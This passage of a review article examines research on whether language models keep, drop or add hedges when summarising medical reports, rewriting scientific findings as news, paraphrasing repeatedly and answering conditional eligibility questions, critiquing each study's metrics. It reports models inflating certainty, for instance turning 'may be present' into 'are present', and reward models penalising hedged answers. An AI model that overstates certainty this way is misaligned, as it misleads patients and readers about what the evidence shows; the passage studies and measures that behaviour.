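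Paraphrase is a bigger problem. The search for targets accepts different names for the same medical concept, but it probably misses some plain-English descriptions of diseases. Haiku's patient versions supposedly kept only a third of the targets, although it was prompted to rewrite the text, not shorten it. Some of the targets counted as missing were probably there in other words.

The same applies to hedges. Du and colleagues do not explain how they measured how certain the output was. If they used their list of cues, a version written for patients that said "there is a chance that you have pneumonia" would count as a definite assertion, because "there is a chance" is not on the list.

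Dropping "no evidence of" reverses a finding instead of overstating it. The paper does not specify whether a lost negation counts as a certainty assertion, and it does not report rates separately for each level, even though 35% of the pairs are "certain absent".

If the models retained negated targets as often as hedged ones, 35 of every 100 retained targets were negated in the source and 65 were hedged. In Haiku's patient versions with the plain prompt, only 34 of every 100 retained targets were at the right level, so Haiku would have got at least one negation wrong even if it lost every hedge. In the other five conditions with the plain prompt, if the models got every negation right, only 3 to 10 of the 65 hedged targets would be at the right level.

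Both results are hard to believe, given that the models can identify negations almost perfectly. The models may have left out many of the diagnoses that doctors had ruled out, which would be reasonable in a summary, or the scoring may have missed negations that the models reworded. For example, "The scan did not show pneumonia" faithfully rewords "no evidence of pneumonia" for patients, but it contains none of the nine listed negation cues.

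The four rates for retained targets should also add up to 100%, but their totals range from 84% to 93%. The paper does not explain the missing cases, which could include lost negations or outputs that fit no level. If all the missing cases in Haiku's plain summaries were correct, its uncertainty retained rate would rise from 43% to 51%.

Most of these problems bias the results towards finding too much certainty. A scorer that overlooks a reworded hedge counts the claim as a definite assertion, so the finding that models almost always err towards certainty is less secure than it looks. The benchmark also contains no plain assertions, so it can't detect a model that turns "pneumonia" into "possible pneumonia", and the over-hedging rates of 1% to 2% don't show that this is rare. The benefit of the guarded prompt may also be partly an effect of scoring, since hedges copied word for word are easier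 for the scorer to find.

### Changing the hedge in the source

Another way to test a model is to change a phrase in the source and see whether the output changes with it. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, did this with the concluding sections of CT and MRI reports. In one report, they changed "no evidence" of an inflamed gallbladder to "cannot exclude". The patient summary of the new version correctly said that inflammation could not be ruled out.

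Six models summarised 300 reports before and after such changes, with GPT-5 as the judge. The table shows how often summaries from the two best-rated models failed to reflect a change.

| Changed term | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence term | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptor, such as "mild" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Anatomical term | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

GPT-5-mini was nearly three times as likely to miss a changed confidence term as a changed disease. The confidence category may also leave out some of the hardest cases. Both models missed more than half of the changes involving "suspicious", which was classed as a descriptor even though Du and colleagues list "suspicious for" as an uncertainty cue.

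Even so, about 80% of the changed confidence terms reached the patient summary. In the benchmark by Du and colleagues, only 11% to 18% of pairs stayed intact in patient versions with the plain prompt. The radiology texts were much shorter and the models were different, but the gap is so wide that how paraphrases were scored probably explains some of it.

The radiology figures have their own errors. Paschali and colleagues recorded a miss when a changed term did not appear in GPT-5's list of differences, so GPT-5 could detect a change and still be marked wrong if the matching program did not recognise its wording. But GPT-5's instructions mention the true list of changes, which may have led it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

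GPT-5 also gave each summary a pass or fail for "certainty fidelity", and GPT-5-mini passed about 85% of the time when terms had been changed. This score is weaker evidence because the instructions define a fail as increased certainty and don't cover summaries that add doubt. Two radiologists who rated 105 summaries also agreed at a macro-F1 of only 0.50, which is no better than chance. If two raters each pass a share *p* of the summaries at random, the expected F1 is about *p* for passes and 1 − *p* for fails, which averages 0.5 for any *p*. GPT-5's agreement with the radiologists was hardly higher, at 0.52 and 0.54.

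The study offers some evidence that models add qualifiers as well as drop them. Paschali and colleagues sorted 100 unsupported additions in GPT-5-mini's summaries and classed 12 as added confidence qualifiers. The largest group was 45 recommendations for follow-up that the radiologist had not made.

### Counting hedges without following them

Counting the hedges in two texts is easier than tracing each one, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) compared the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos with summaries by Qwen2, a small open model. They separated formal hedges, such as the Japanese for "it is considered that", from conversational ones, such as the words for "might" and "I wonder".

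Hedging decreased overall in the summaries relative to length, although formal hedges became more common as conversational ones became rarer. Words that express certainty also became rarer, so the summaries did not simply sound more confident. Some of the lost hedges may have been little more than fillers, since the conversational list includes the Japanese for "kind of". Counts alone can't show whether any medical claim lost a hedge it needed.

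Wake and colleagues also asked another model to judge whether each video was misleading. It identified 63 of the 64 misleading videos from the full transcripts but only 32 from the summaries. It also correctly accepted eight of the ten sound videos from the summaries, compared with four from the transcripts. The loss of hedges may have contributed to these differences, but the summaries also contained less emotional and social language and a higher proportion of institutional and technical terms. Extracting whole sentences from the transcripts did not significantly change the rate of hedging, but the model still missed nine misleading videos, probably because the extracts left out most of the relevant sentences.

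Researchers can also count how people change a model's hedges. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. They compared 62,811 sections of these drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. In the text they reworded, clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the editing made the notes express more uncertainty.

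However, the reworded text also grew, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. The rate of hedging therefore barely changed, from about 29 hedges per thousand words before editing to 30 after. The individual substitutions are better evidence. Clinicians replaced "likely" with "possibly" or "possible" 91 times, and the reverse is not among the ten most common changes. Without the recorded conversations, it's impossible to tell whether they were restoring doubt the software had dropped or adding caution of their own.

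### A model's certainty about its next word

Research on "uncertainty-aware" summarisation sometimes concerns a different kind of uncertainty. Partalidou, Passali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Summarization of Cardiovascular Articles*, measured how sure biomedical models were of each word as they wrote. A model assigns a probability *P*(*w*) to every possible next word or word fragment *w*. The paper's two measures are

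certainty: *C* = max *P*(*w*)

entropy: *E* = −Σ *P*(*w*) log *P*(*w*),

averaged over the summary. Certainty is high when one candidate is much more probable than the rest, and entropy is high when the probability is spread over many candidates.

Like calibration, neither measure shows whether the summary has kept the source's hedges. If an article says a drug "may reduce" the risk of stroke, a model that gives "reduces" a probability of 0.9 gets the same certainty score for that word as a model that gives "may" the same probability.

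Partalidou and colleagues argue that a trustworthy model should be both factual and confident, and they report strong correlations between the two for some models, but the evidence is thin. For one model, they report a correlation of −0.96 with a p-value of 0.04, which is the p-value that four data points would give. They also scored factuality automatically against each article's abstract, with no human check, so a hedge that appeared only in the body of the article did not affect the score.

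## Controlled experiments on rewriting

A program that searches a summary for listed phrases can miss a hedge that a model has reworded. Another approach is to have a model rewrite a single sentence and then ask which version sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues did this with 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. A model rewriting one sentence has little opportunity to drop or add claims, so a change in certainty is easier to separate from a change in content.

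Five models paraphrased the scientific findings and, in a separate task, rewrote them as a New York Times journalist might. They also paraphrased the radiology sentences and, in another task, put them into simpler language.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Let *c*(*x*) be how certain a text *x* sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The certainty difference for one rewrite is

δ = *c*(output) − *c*(source),

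so a positive value means that the output sounds more certain. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. It is the sum of an upward rate (δ > 0) and a downward rate (δ < 0). If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their sources and 15 sound less certain, the distortion rate is 45%, and upward shifts are twice as common as downward ones.

Nobody can measure *c* directly. Older classifiers score each text separately, and in trials their scores barely changed when a sentence became more certain. One gave 0.997 to a sentence with "suggested" and 0.999 to the same sentence with "strongly support". Belem and colleagues therefore estimated δ by showing both versions to a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, as "Text A" and "Text B", without revealing which was the source. The judge analyzed the signs of certainty in each and then chose one of five verdicts, from "Clearly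 A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.

Judge models can favour a text because of its position in a pair, so this one judged every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts agreed on direction but not strength, the weaker one counted. If they conflicted, the pair counted as a tie. The verdicts conflicted on between 7% and 18% of the science pairs, depending on the model and task.

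To validate the judge, 129 annotators each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. They agreed with each other only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Belem and colleagues also calculated how well each annotator's verdicts correlated with the average verdict of the others. The mean correlation was 0.34 for the annotators and 0.47 for the judge, so the judge was closer to the consensus than a typical annotator.

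This supports using the judge to compare models, but with a correlation of 0.47, the judge could still be wrong about many single sentences. The annotators compared only scientific findings, so their answers don't show how well the judge handles radiology. In one radiology example, fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude" according to the source. According to the rewrite, it is difficult to determine whether there is fluid there. The judge rated the rewrite clearly more certain, although both sentences leave the question open.

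Belem and colleagues tested an earlier version of the judge prompt on artificial pairs, made by having two models edit findings to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain. The judge identified 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. Of 100 pairs that should have matched, it rated nine edited versions as more certain and four as less certain. Some of those edits may really have changed the certainty, since human checkers also agreed poorly on this group. Even so, this measure might show errors for a model that never changed a sentence's certainty, and more of those errors might be overstatements than understatements.

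### Results by task and model

The last two columns of the table show the upward rate divided by the downward rate, so a figure above 1 means the model raised certainty more often than it lowered it.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Up/down, science | Up/down, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
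| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The models distorted claims most when they rewrote them as news. One source sentence reported that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can be used to make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence", but Claude Haiku wrote "Scientists have discovered" and Gemini wrote "Researchers have discovered". Haiku's distortion rate was 27 percentage points higher for news than for paraphrases, while GPT-5.4 nano's was seven points higher.

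Most of these shifts were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only verdicts of "clearly" more or less certain, the rate for news fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The 75.3% figure therefore includes many changes a reader might not notice. Among the clear shifts, four of the five models still had more upward than downward ones.

Models distorted radiology sentences less than scientific ones. Belem and colleagues suggest that models have met many general scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar phrasing, whereas they know nothing about a particular patient. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompts differed. When paraphrasing science, models were told to avoid copying phrases from the source, which encourages replacing "suggests" with another verb. They were not told this when paraphrasing radiology. When simplifying radiology, they were instructed to preserve all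 clinical information and add no interpretation, and four of the five models distorted less than when paraphrasing it. The sample may also have contributed, because half of the radiology sentences came from a group that a classifier had rated as certain, and there are few ways to distort a sentence like "The right lung is clear".

The dataset of scientific findings pairs each one with a real news sentence, so Belem and colleagues could apply the same judge to human writing. The judge detected a shift in 23.9% of the human versions and in 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' versions. They warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had more context and different aims and weren't following the same instructions. The human figure may also be lower because the study used only pairs that annotators had rated at least 4 out of 5 for carrying the same information, which probably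 excluded some of the worst distortions.

### Whether models lean towards certainty

Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it on both science and radiology. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science, but leaned most strongly toward raising it on radiology. Llama 3.3 was also balanced on science, but lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, which measured scope rather than certainty, Llama 3.3 broadened the most conclusions.

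Llama's result also depends on the judge. When Belem and colleagues repeated the evaluation with an older classifier, Llama was rated as raising certainty more often than lowering it in all four tasks (11.8% versus 1.2% for paraphrased radiology). The classifier agreed less well with human consensus than GPT-5.4 mini did, so its ratings aren't decisive, but they make Llama's exception less certain than the table suggests.

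Rewrites could also be more certain on average without any bias in the model. A heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain, so even random changes would tend to raise the certainty of a sample made up mostly of such sentences. The reverse is true of flat assertions.

To test this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by having the judge compare them with each other. A statistical model turned the results into a strength λ for each sentence. Leaving ties aside, the probability that the judge finds sentence *i* more certain than sentence *j* is

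*P* = λ*ᵢ* / (λ*ᵢ* + λ*ⱼ*).

They then compared the least certain quarter of the ranked sentences with the most certain quarter. They argue that floor and ceiling effects should roughly cancel out because the two groups were the same size. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences more certain, but made only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones less certain. On radiology, models made 25% to 30% of the least certain sentences more certain and fewer than 16% of the most certain ones less certain, with Llama again an exception.

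The argument has a gap, because groups of equal size can differ in how far their strengths lie from the middle. Among the example scientific sentences, a typical strength is about 4.7 at the top of the ranking, 0.19 in the middle and 0.002 at the bottom. The top sentence would beat the middle one at odds of about 25 to 1, and the middle one would beat the bottom one at odds of about 90 to 1. Hedged sentences therefore seem to lie further from the middle than confident ones, so a model that moved every sentence toward the middle would raise certainty more than it lowered it.

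Claude Haiku and Gemini made about 20% of the most certain scientific sentences sound even more certain. This result is more telling because a ceiling on certainty should prevent such changes. In one example, Gemini rewrote "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact" to say that the analysis "proves" a "widespread and long-term impact".

### Larger models

Belem and colleagues also ran the news task and the radiology paraphrases on larger models. The downward figures below are the published totals minus the upward rates.

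| Model | News, up | News, down | Radiology, up | Radiology, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
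| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Larger models did better in some cases. In news, total distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku to 55.7% for Opus, almost entirely because of fewer upward shifts. It fell by only six points in the Gemini family, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version. In radiology, Gemini's total fell from 24.3% to 18.6%, but Claude's barely changed, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini.

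The direction of the errors varies more than an average would suggest. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it when writing news, but raised it almost six times as often as it lowered it when paraphrasing radiology. A general preference for confident language cannot explain both results. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge and may have favored its own output, but the older classifier also found that GPT-5.4 mini lowered certainty more often than it raised it in news.

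Downward shifts like GPT-5.4's are also errors. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) treats comparison with the source as essential for distinguishing ordinary caution from defensive writing.

### Whole abstracts and reports

The rates were lower when models rewrote whole documents. Belem and colleagues used 500 research abstracts and the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. They chose abstracts from 2020 because people had almost certainly written them. The judge matched claims or sentences that appeared in both versions, then compared their certainty. It found distortion in 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims in abstracts and in 2.0% to 5.0% of the matched sentences in reports.

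This doesn't mean that models are more accurate with longer texts, because half of the single radiology sentences came from a group rated as uncertain, whereas a complete findings section is mostly plain description. Small rates per sentence also add up. The findings sections averaged about six sentences, so at Claude Haiku's rate of 3.4% per sentence, about one report in five (1 − 0.966⁶ ≈ 0.19) would contain at least one shift if the errors were independent.

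The tilt was stronger in abstracts than in single sentences. The ratio of upward to downward shifts ranged from 3.1 to 11.3, depending on the model. For radiology reports, it ranged from 0.9 to 4.6. These figures are provisional because nobody compared this version of the judge with human readers. It was checked only on 160 artificial radiology pairs, which also helped refine the prompt.

### Rewriting the same text repeatedly

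Text often passes through several models before anyone reads it. One may condense a report, another translate it, and a third answer a question from the result. Small changes in meaning could add up, especially if later models receive only the previous version.

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly, producing five versions, and compared each version with the original. On science, most of the distortion occurred in the first paraphrase, and the shares of sentences made more certain and less certain then levelled off. On radiology, the share made more certain kept rising. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share made less certain hardly changed for any model and stayed below 15% for all except Llama.

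In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became a statement that effusions "may be present" and later that they "are present". Each step looks minor, but the last version presents the radiologist's suspicion as a finding. Sentences that had become more certain than their source rarely returned to the original level of certainty in later versions. Sentences that had become less certain were more likely to end up too certain.

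If each of the five paraphrases had inflated 20% of the sentences not yet inflated, and no inflated sentence had recovered, the final share would have been 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The share rose only to 40%, perhaps because many of the remaining sentences had no hedge to weaken. The radiology sentences had 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific ones. This may be why only the radiology rate kept rising, but Belem and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, because the two sets differ in many other ways.

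Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each of 100 calls received only the previous message and a request to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The chains began with an invented 195-word news story about library renovations, in which Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details. Two of these were hedges, including a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". By the end, the story had shrunk to about 50 words and kept an average of 8.8 details. The hedges had a half-life of one step, whereas the city's name always survived.

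Ghafouri and Ferrara call this certainty inflation because the hedged statements often survived without their hedges. But the claims they tracked, including the councilman's view that the timeline was unrealistic, also had a half-life of one step. Some hedges must therefore have disappeared along with their claims, which is omission rather than overstatement. The experiment included only two hedges in one story, so it can't show how common each outcome is.

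In their second experiment, not all texts drifted towards certainty. They wrote ten short texts with the same content about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". The texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 on an assertiveness scale of 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten averaged close to 4.4. The four most hedged texts gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, while the five most assertive lost between 1.3 and 2.6.

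This model therefore moved both tentative and overconfident texts towards moderate confidence, and it moved the overconfident ones further. Such a pull would often look like inflation, because scientists and radiologists use words like "may" far more often than phrases like "mathematical fact". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar shift in essays, where heavy use of AI moved writers from arguing for or against a position towards neutrality. But a pull towards the middle does not explain why Claude and Gemini strengthened sentences that were already confident.

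Repeated translation is another kind of chain, in which each step aims to keep the whole meaning. Mohamed et al. (2025) found that distortion accumulated over successive translations and that careful prompting reduced it. They examined changes in facts, while *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) examines changes in wording. It put 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation into another language and back, using 17 combinations of languages, models and chain designs.

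Hedges became rarer across the rounds, while evidential markers, which indicate where information comes from, and factive markers, which present a statement as true, became more common. Passive sentences that use "by" to name who did something also became rarer, so some of the articles may no longer identify who was responsible for an action. These are word counts, so they don't show how many claims became too strong. The paper states only that the changes could make tentative claims read as more certain.

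### Asking a model to preserve certainty

The obvious remedy is to instruct the model to be faithful to the source. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one after another. The first asked the model to preserve the meaning of the original, the second told it not to hallucinate, and the third was "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. The first two reduced upward and downward shifts by roughly the same proportion. Only the third brought the ratio of upward to downward shifts close to 1 or below it. In the paraphrases, upward shifts fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while downward shifts fell less, from about 24% to 21%.

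Errors that balance out in this way still change the certainty of individual claims. Suppose that a model changes one patient's "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" and another's "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia". The average certainty difference is zero, but both reports are now wrong. The full prompt removed most of the average shift, yet the judge still rated about 40% of rewrites as more or less certain than their sources. Some of that 40% is probably error by the judge, and much of it consists of slight shifts, but an evaluation that reported only the average would miss all of it.

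The experiment doesn't show what the third instruction would do alone, because it always followed the other two. The guarded prompts in Du and colleagues' clinical benchmark also reduced unwarranted certainty without eliminating it. Generating several rewrites and discarding those whose certainty differs from the source might be more promising. Belem and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. It would need a judge that is reliable on single sentences, and their own judge is least reliable on these.

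### Length, chance and prior belief

Shortening is part of the reason rewrites sound too certain, but models also strengthen claims by substituting words. Hedges take up words, so a model that writes more briefly may cut them, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound too certain. But rewriting as news still had an effect after Belem and colleagues adjusted for length, similarity of meaning and the model used. Even among rewrites that differed from the source by no more than one word, several models raised the certainty of about 45% to 55% of the news sentences.

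Random word choice is a less likely explanation. Models normally pick each word with some randomness, so they could drop a hedge by chance. But when Belem and colleagues made the models always choose the most probable next word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly because of more upward shifts. The more confident wording was apparently often the most probable.

This may be surprising, given that Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at temperature 0. But the two studies used different models, tasks and measures, and a setting that keeps a summary in the past tense does not necessarily preserve its hedges. Lowering the temperature is therefore not a general remedy for overstatement.

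Belem and colleagues also asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim and how certain they were. The answers had almost no relation to the changes in the rewrites, with a correlation of about −0.1. A third explanation, that models strengthen the claims they "believe" and weaken those they doubt, is therefore unlikely. The familiar-phrasing explanation is still possible, since a model may have learned how such sentences are usually worded without holding any consistent view on whether they are true.

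### Learned conventions

Models may also have learned how confident each kind of writing usually sounds. Science journalism tends to use confident language, while radiologists have settled conventions for expressing doubt. The results for news fit this explanation, especially since models that had kept more hedges when paraphrasing switched to "discovered" when writing news. However, models also distorted claims in plain paraphrases, which had no journalistic style to imitate, and their news versions shifted claims more often than real news articles did.

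*SciZoom* (2026) reports that common hedges in machine-learning and language-processing abstracts fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into wide use. Researchers could be letting models edit their abstracts, but they could also have started writing more assertively themselves. Later models trained on these abstracts could learn to write scientific prose less cautiously.

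### Training on human preferences

The last explanation is the training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. If people dislike hedging, or reward models give hedged answers lower scores, the assistant may learn to avoid it.

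The main evidence comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which compared early GPT-3 and Llama 2 models at different stages of training by prompting them to answer multiple-choice questions and express their confidence. The models used more weakeners, such as "maybe", than strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", before RLHF, but more strengtheners than weakeners after it.

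Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model on the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings, such as "It's", scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for openings with a strengthener and −1.86 for those with a weakener. The bias was much smaller in the human choices used to train the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the annotators disliked hedging but did not favour emphatic confidence.

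The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and one that led a major ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, although they should prefer the hedged one because it warns the reader. Hedging the right answer also reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one, by 22.6% on average.

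Fein and colleagues could reduce this penalty without retraining the reward models. They averaged a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, over hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct answers. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction **p** that represents hedging. For a new answer with state **h**, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**.

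The corrected models penalised hedges less, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. But Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant with the corrected scores, so they don't know whether such training would make it hedge more appropriately.

Whether the bias begins in preference training is less clear. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted expressions of certainty in four datasets of example answers, which developers use before RLHF, and found that most were strengtheners in three of the datasets. But the early GPT-3 model that had learned from examples alone still preferred weakeners. Other parts of training may contribute too. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that the probabilities of two families of open models became more concentrated at each successive stage of training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising long answers removes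 hedges, but does not test this directly.

All of this evidence concerns how models express confidence in their own answers, and a model could easily learn to drop "I'm not sure" from those while keeping a radiologist's "possible". The reward scores also suggest a more specific preference than one for confidence, since plain statements scored far above emphatic ones. An assistant trained on such scores might remove both hedges and strong claims, much as Gemini did in the sweetener texts, but would be unlikely to change "show" to "prove".

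Belem and colleagues therefore treat preference training as a hypothesised cause of the changes in certainty. To test this, researchers would give one model the same sentences before and after each stage of training and compare how it changes their certainty. Fein and colleagues' correction suggests also comparing two assistants that differ only in whether their reward model penalises hedging.

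## Question answering when the correct answer depends on conditions

A model that rewrites a sentence has the qualifier in front of it. To answer a question from a long document, a model must find the qualifiers, which may be pages apart, and work out which ones matter to the person asking. Suppose a county council publishes this rule:

> You can get a £300 heating grant if you are 66 or over and live in the county. You cannot get the grant if you live in a care home.

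A heating grant is open to people aged 66 or over who live in the county and not in a care home. A 70-year-old asks, "Can I get the heating grant?" without saying where they live. The full answer is "Yes, if you live in the county and not in a care home. Otherwise, no." An answer that leaves out the conditions about residence would be "Yes, the grant is for people aged 66 or over."

| Lives in the county | Lives in a care home | Correct answer | Flattened "yes" |
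|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Right |
| Yes | Yes | No | Misleading |
| No | No | No | Misleading |
| No | Yes | No | Misleading |

A flat "no" would mislead only the eligible askers in the first row, but they may be the majority. If nine in ten askers are eligible, "no" misleads nine times as many people as "yes". The consequences also differ, because a false "yes" leads to a wasted application, while a false "no" may stop an eligible person from applying.

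Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* describes a real case of the false "no". In August and September 2025, Propel, a company that works on access to benefits, asked 44 models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could be eligible for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Thirteen states limit savings, while the other 37 and Washington, DC, have no limit for most applicants. GPT-3.5 replied that the money "may make you ineligible", which is hedged but doesn't say what eligibility depends on. The best newer models explained that it depends on the state and named the thirteen. But GPT-5 called the money "irrelevant" in the other states, omitting the qualification that this is true only for *most* applicants. Propel asked only one question and gave the models no document to answer from, so the test measured knowledge as well as the handling of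 conditions.

### ShARC: asking for the missing fact

A system can ask the user for missing information instead of listing every possibility. *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ShARC dataset to test this. In the paper's main example, someone working for an employer in Canada asks whether to keep paying UK National Insurance. The rule requires payment when the employer is outside the European Economic Area, but only for the first 52 weeks abroad. The system should therefore ask how long the person has been away.

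For each example, the system receives a short rule, a question, a description of the asker's situation and any earlier follow-up questions with their answers. It must reply "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", or ask another question.

Annotators wrote deliberately incomplete questions about 948 rule texts, on subjects such as grants, benefits and traffic law. Other annotators acted as advisers and asked follow-up questions, which a program answered "yes" or "no" at random. Further annotators filled in the paths that the random answers had missed, so that each rule had a tree of possible conversations. Annotators then wrote scenarios that implied some of the answers, such as "I'm a resident of Germany" for a question about living in the UK. This produced 32,436 examples.

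People chose the right type of reply 93.9% of the time in conversations without scenarios. On the full task, the best system of 2018 reached 61.9%, and a neural network trained on the whole task at once reached 44.8%. Saeidi and colleagues scored the follow-up questions by how many word sequences they shared with a reference question, so a question about the wrong condition could still receive some credit.

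They also tested whether such conversations help people. Users who only answered an assistant's questions reached the right conclusion 93% of the time, compared with 68% for users who read the rule themselves, and took less than half as long. But the assistant in this test always asked the right questions, so the result shows how much a correct system would help.

Later tests use whole benefit programmes. *BeNYfits*, from *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025), requires an agent to determine eligibility in as few turns as possible. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, first published in June 2026, contains 459 scenarios about SNAP, with marking criteria checked by policy experts. The average pass rate was 28.2% when models had to answer at once and 52.7% when they could ask follow-up questions. Web search alone raised it only to 32.7%, while web search and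 follow-up questions together raised it to 58.4%. By October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, had reached 76.9% with both.

Scores improve with conversation, which suggests that many first answers fail because the model doesn't know enough about the asker. However, the score also depends on local office procedures and recent changes in the law, so it doesn't measure how many answers failed because the model dropped a condition.

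### ConditionalQA: listing the conditions

*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) requires a system to answer immediately and list any conditions the answer still depends on. In one example, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. The answer is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK. It may be "no" if another close relative of her husband is in work. The rules also require a close relationship with the deceased, but Ann has already said she was his wife, so the system should leave that condition out.

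The documents are 652 pages from the UK government's website, the longest about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The question writers saw only a table of contents and the opening subsection, so they couldn't fit their questions to the answers. A second group, trained individually, read the full pages and marked the answers and their conditions. The dataset has 3,427 questions, of which 803 have at least one conditional answer. Sun and colleagues created 325 by moving a condition into the asker's scenario, to test whether a system notices that the answer has changed.

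One score covers the answer alone. The other multiplies it by a score for the conditions:

score = answer match × F1(*Ĉ*, *C*),

where *Ĉ* is the set of conditions the system lists and *C* is the correct set. F1 balances two proportions: how many of the listed conditions are correct, and how many of the correct ones appear in the list. In the heating-grant example, a correct "yes" with both remaining limits scores 1. With only the county condition, the two proportions are 1 and 1/2, giving

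F1 = (2 × 1 × ½) / (1 + ½) ≈ 0.67.

With neither, the score is 0. It is also 0 if the answer needs no conditions and the system adds one.

The best overall system in the original tests was FiD, a text generator trained on the dataset.

| | Answer, all questions | Answer and conditions, all questions | Answer, conditional questions | Answer and conditions, conditional questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
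| FiD | 44.4% | 35.0% | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| People | 82.6% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 48.3% |

FiD scored 35.0% without listing any conditions, which was possible because fewer than a quarter of the questions need one. Its 4.7% on conditional questions came from those that also have an unconditional answer. People often missed conditions too, but they answered only 80 questions, of which perhaps 19 were conditional if the sample matched the dataset.

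### Models of 2026 with the whole document

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) gave three newer models the complete document for each of 285 ConditionalQA questions. None of the three is its developer's most capable model.

| Model | Answer | Answer and conditions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 34.6% | 24.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.9% | 35.3% | 12.6 |
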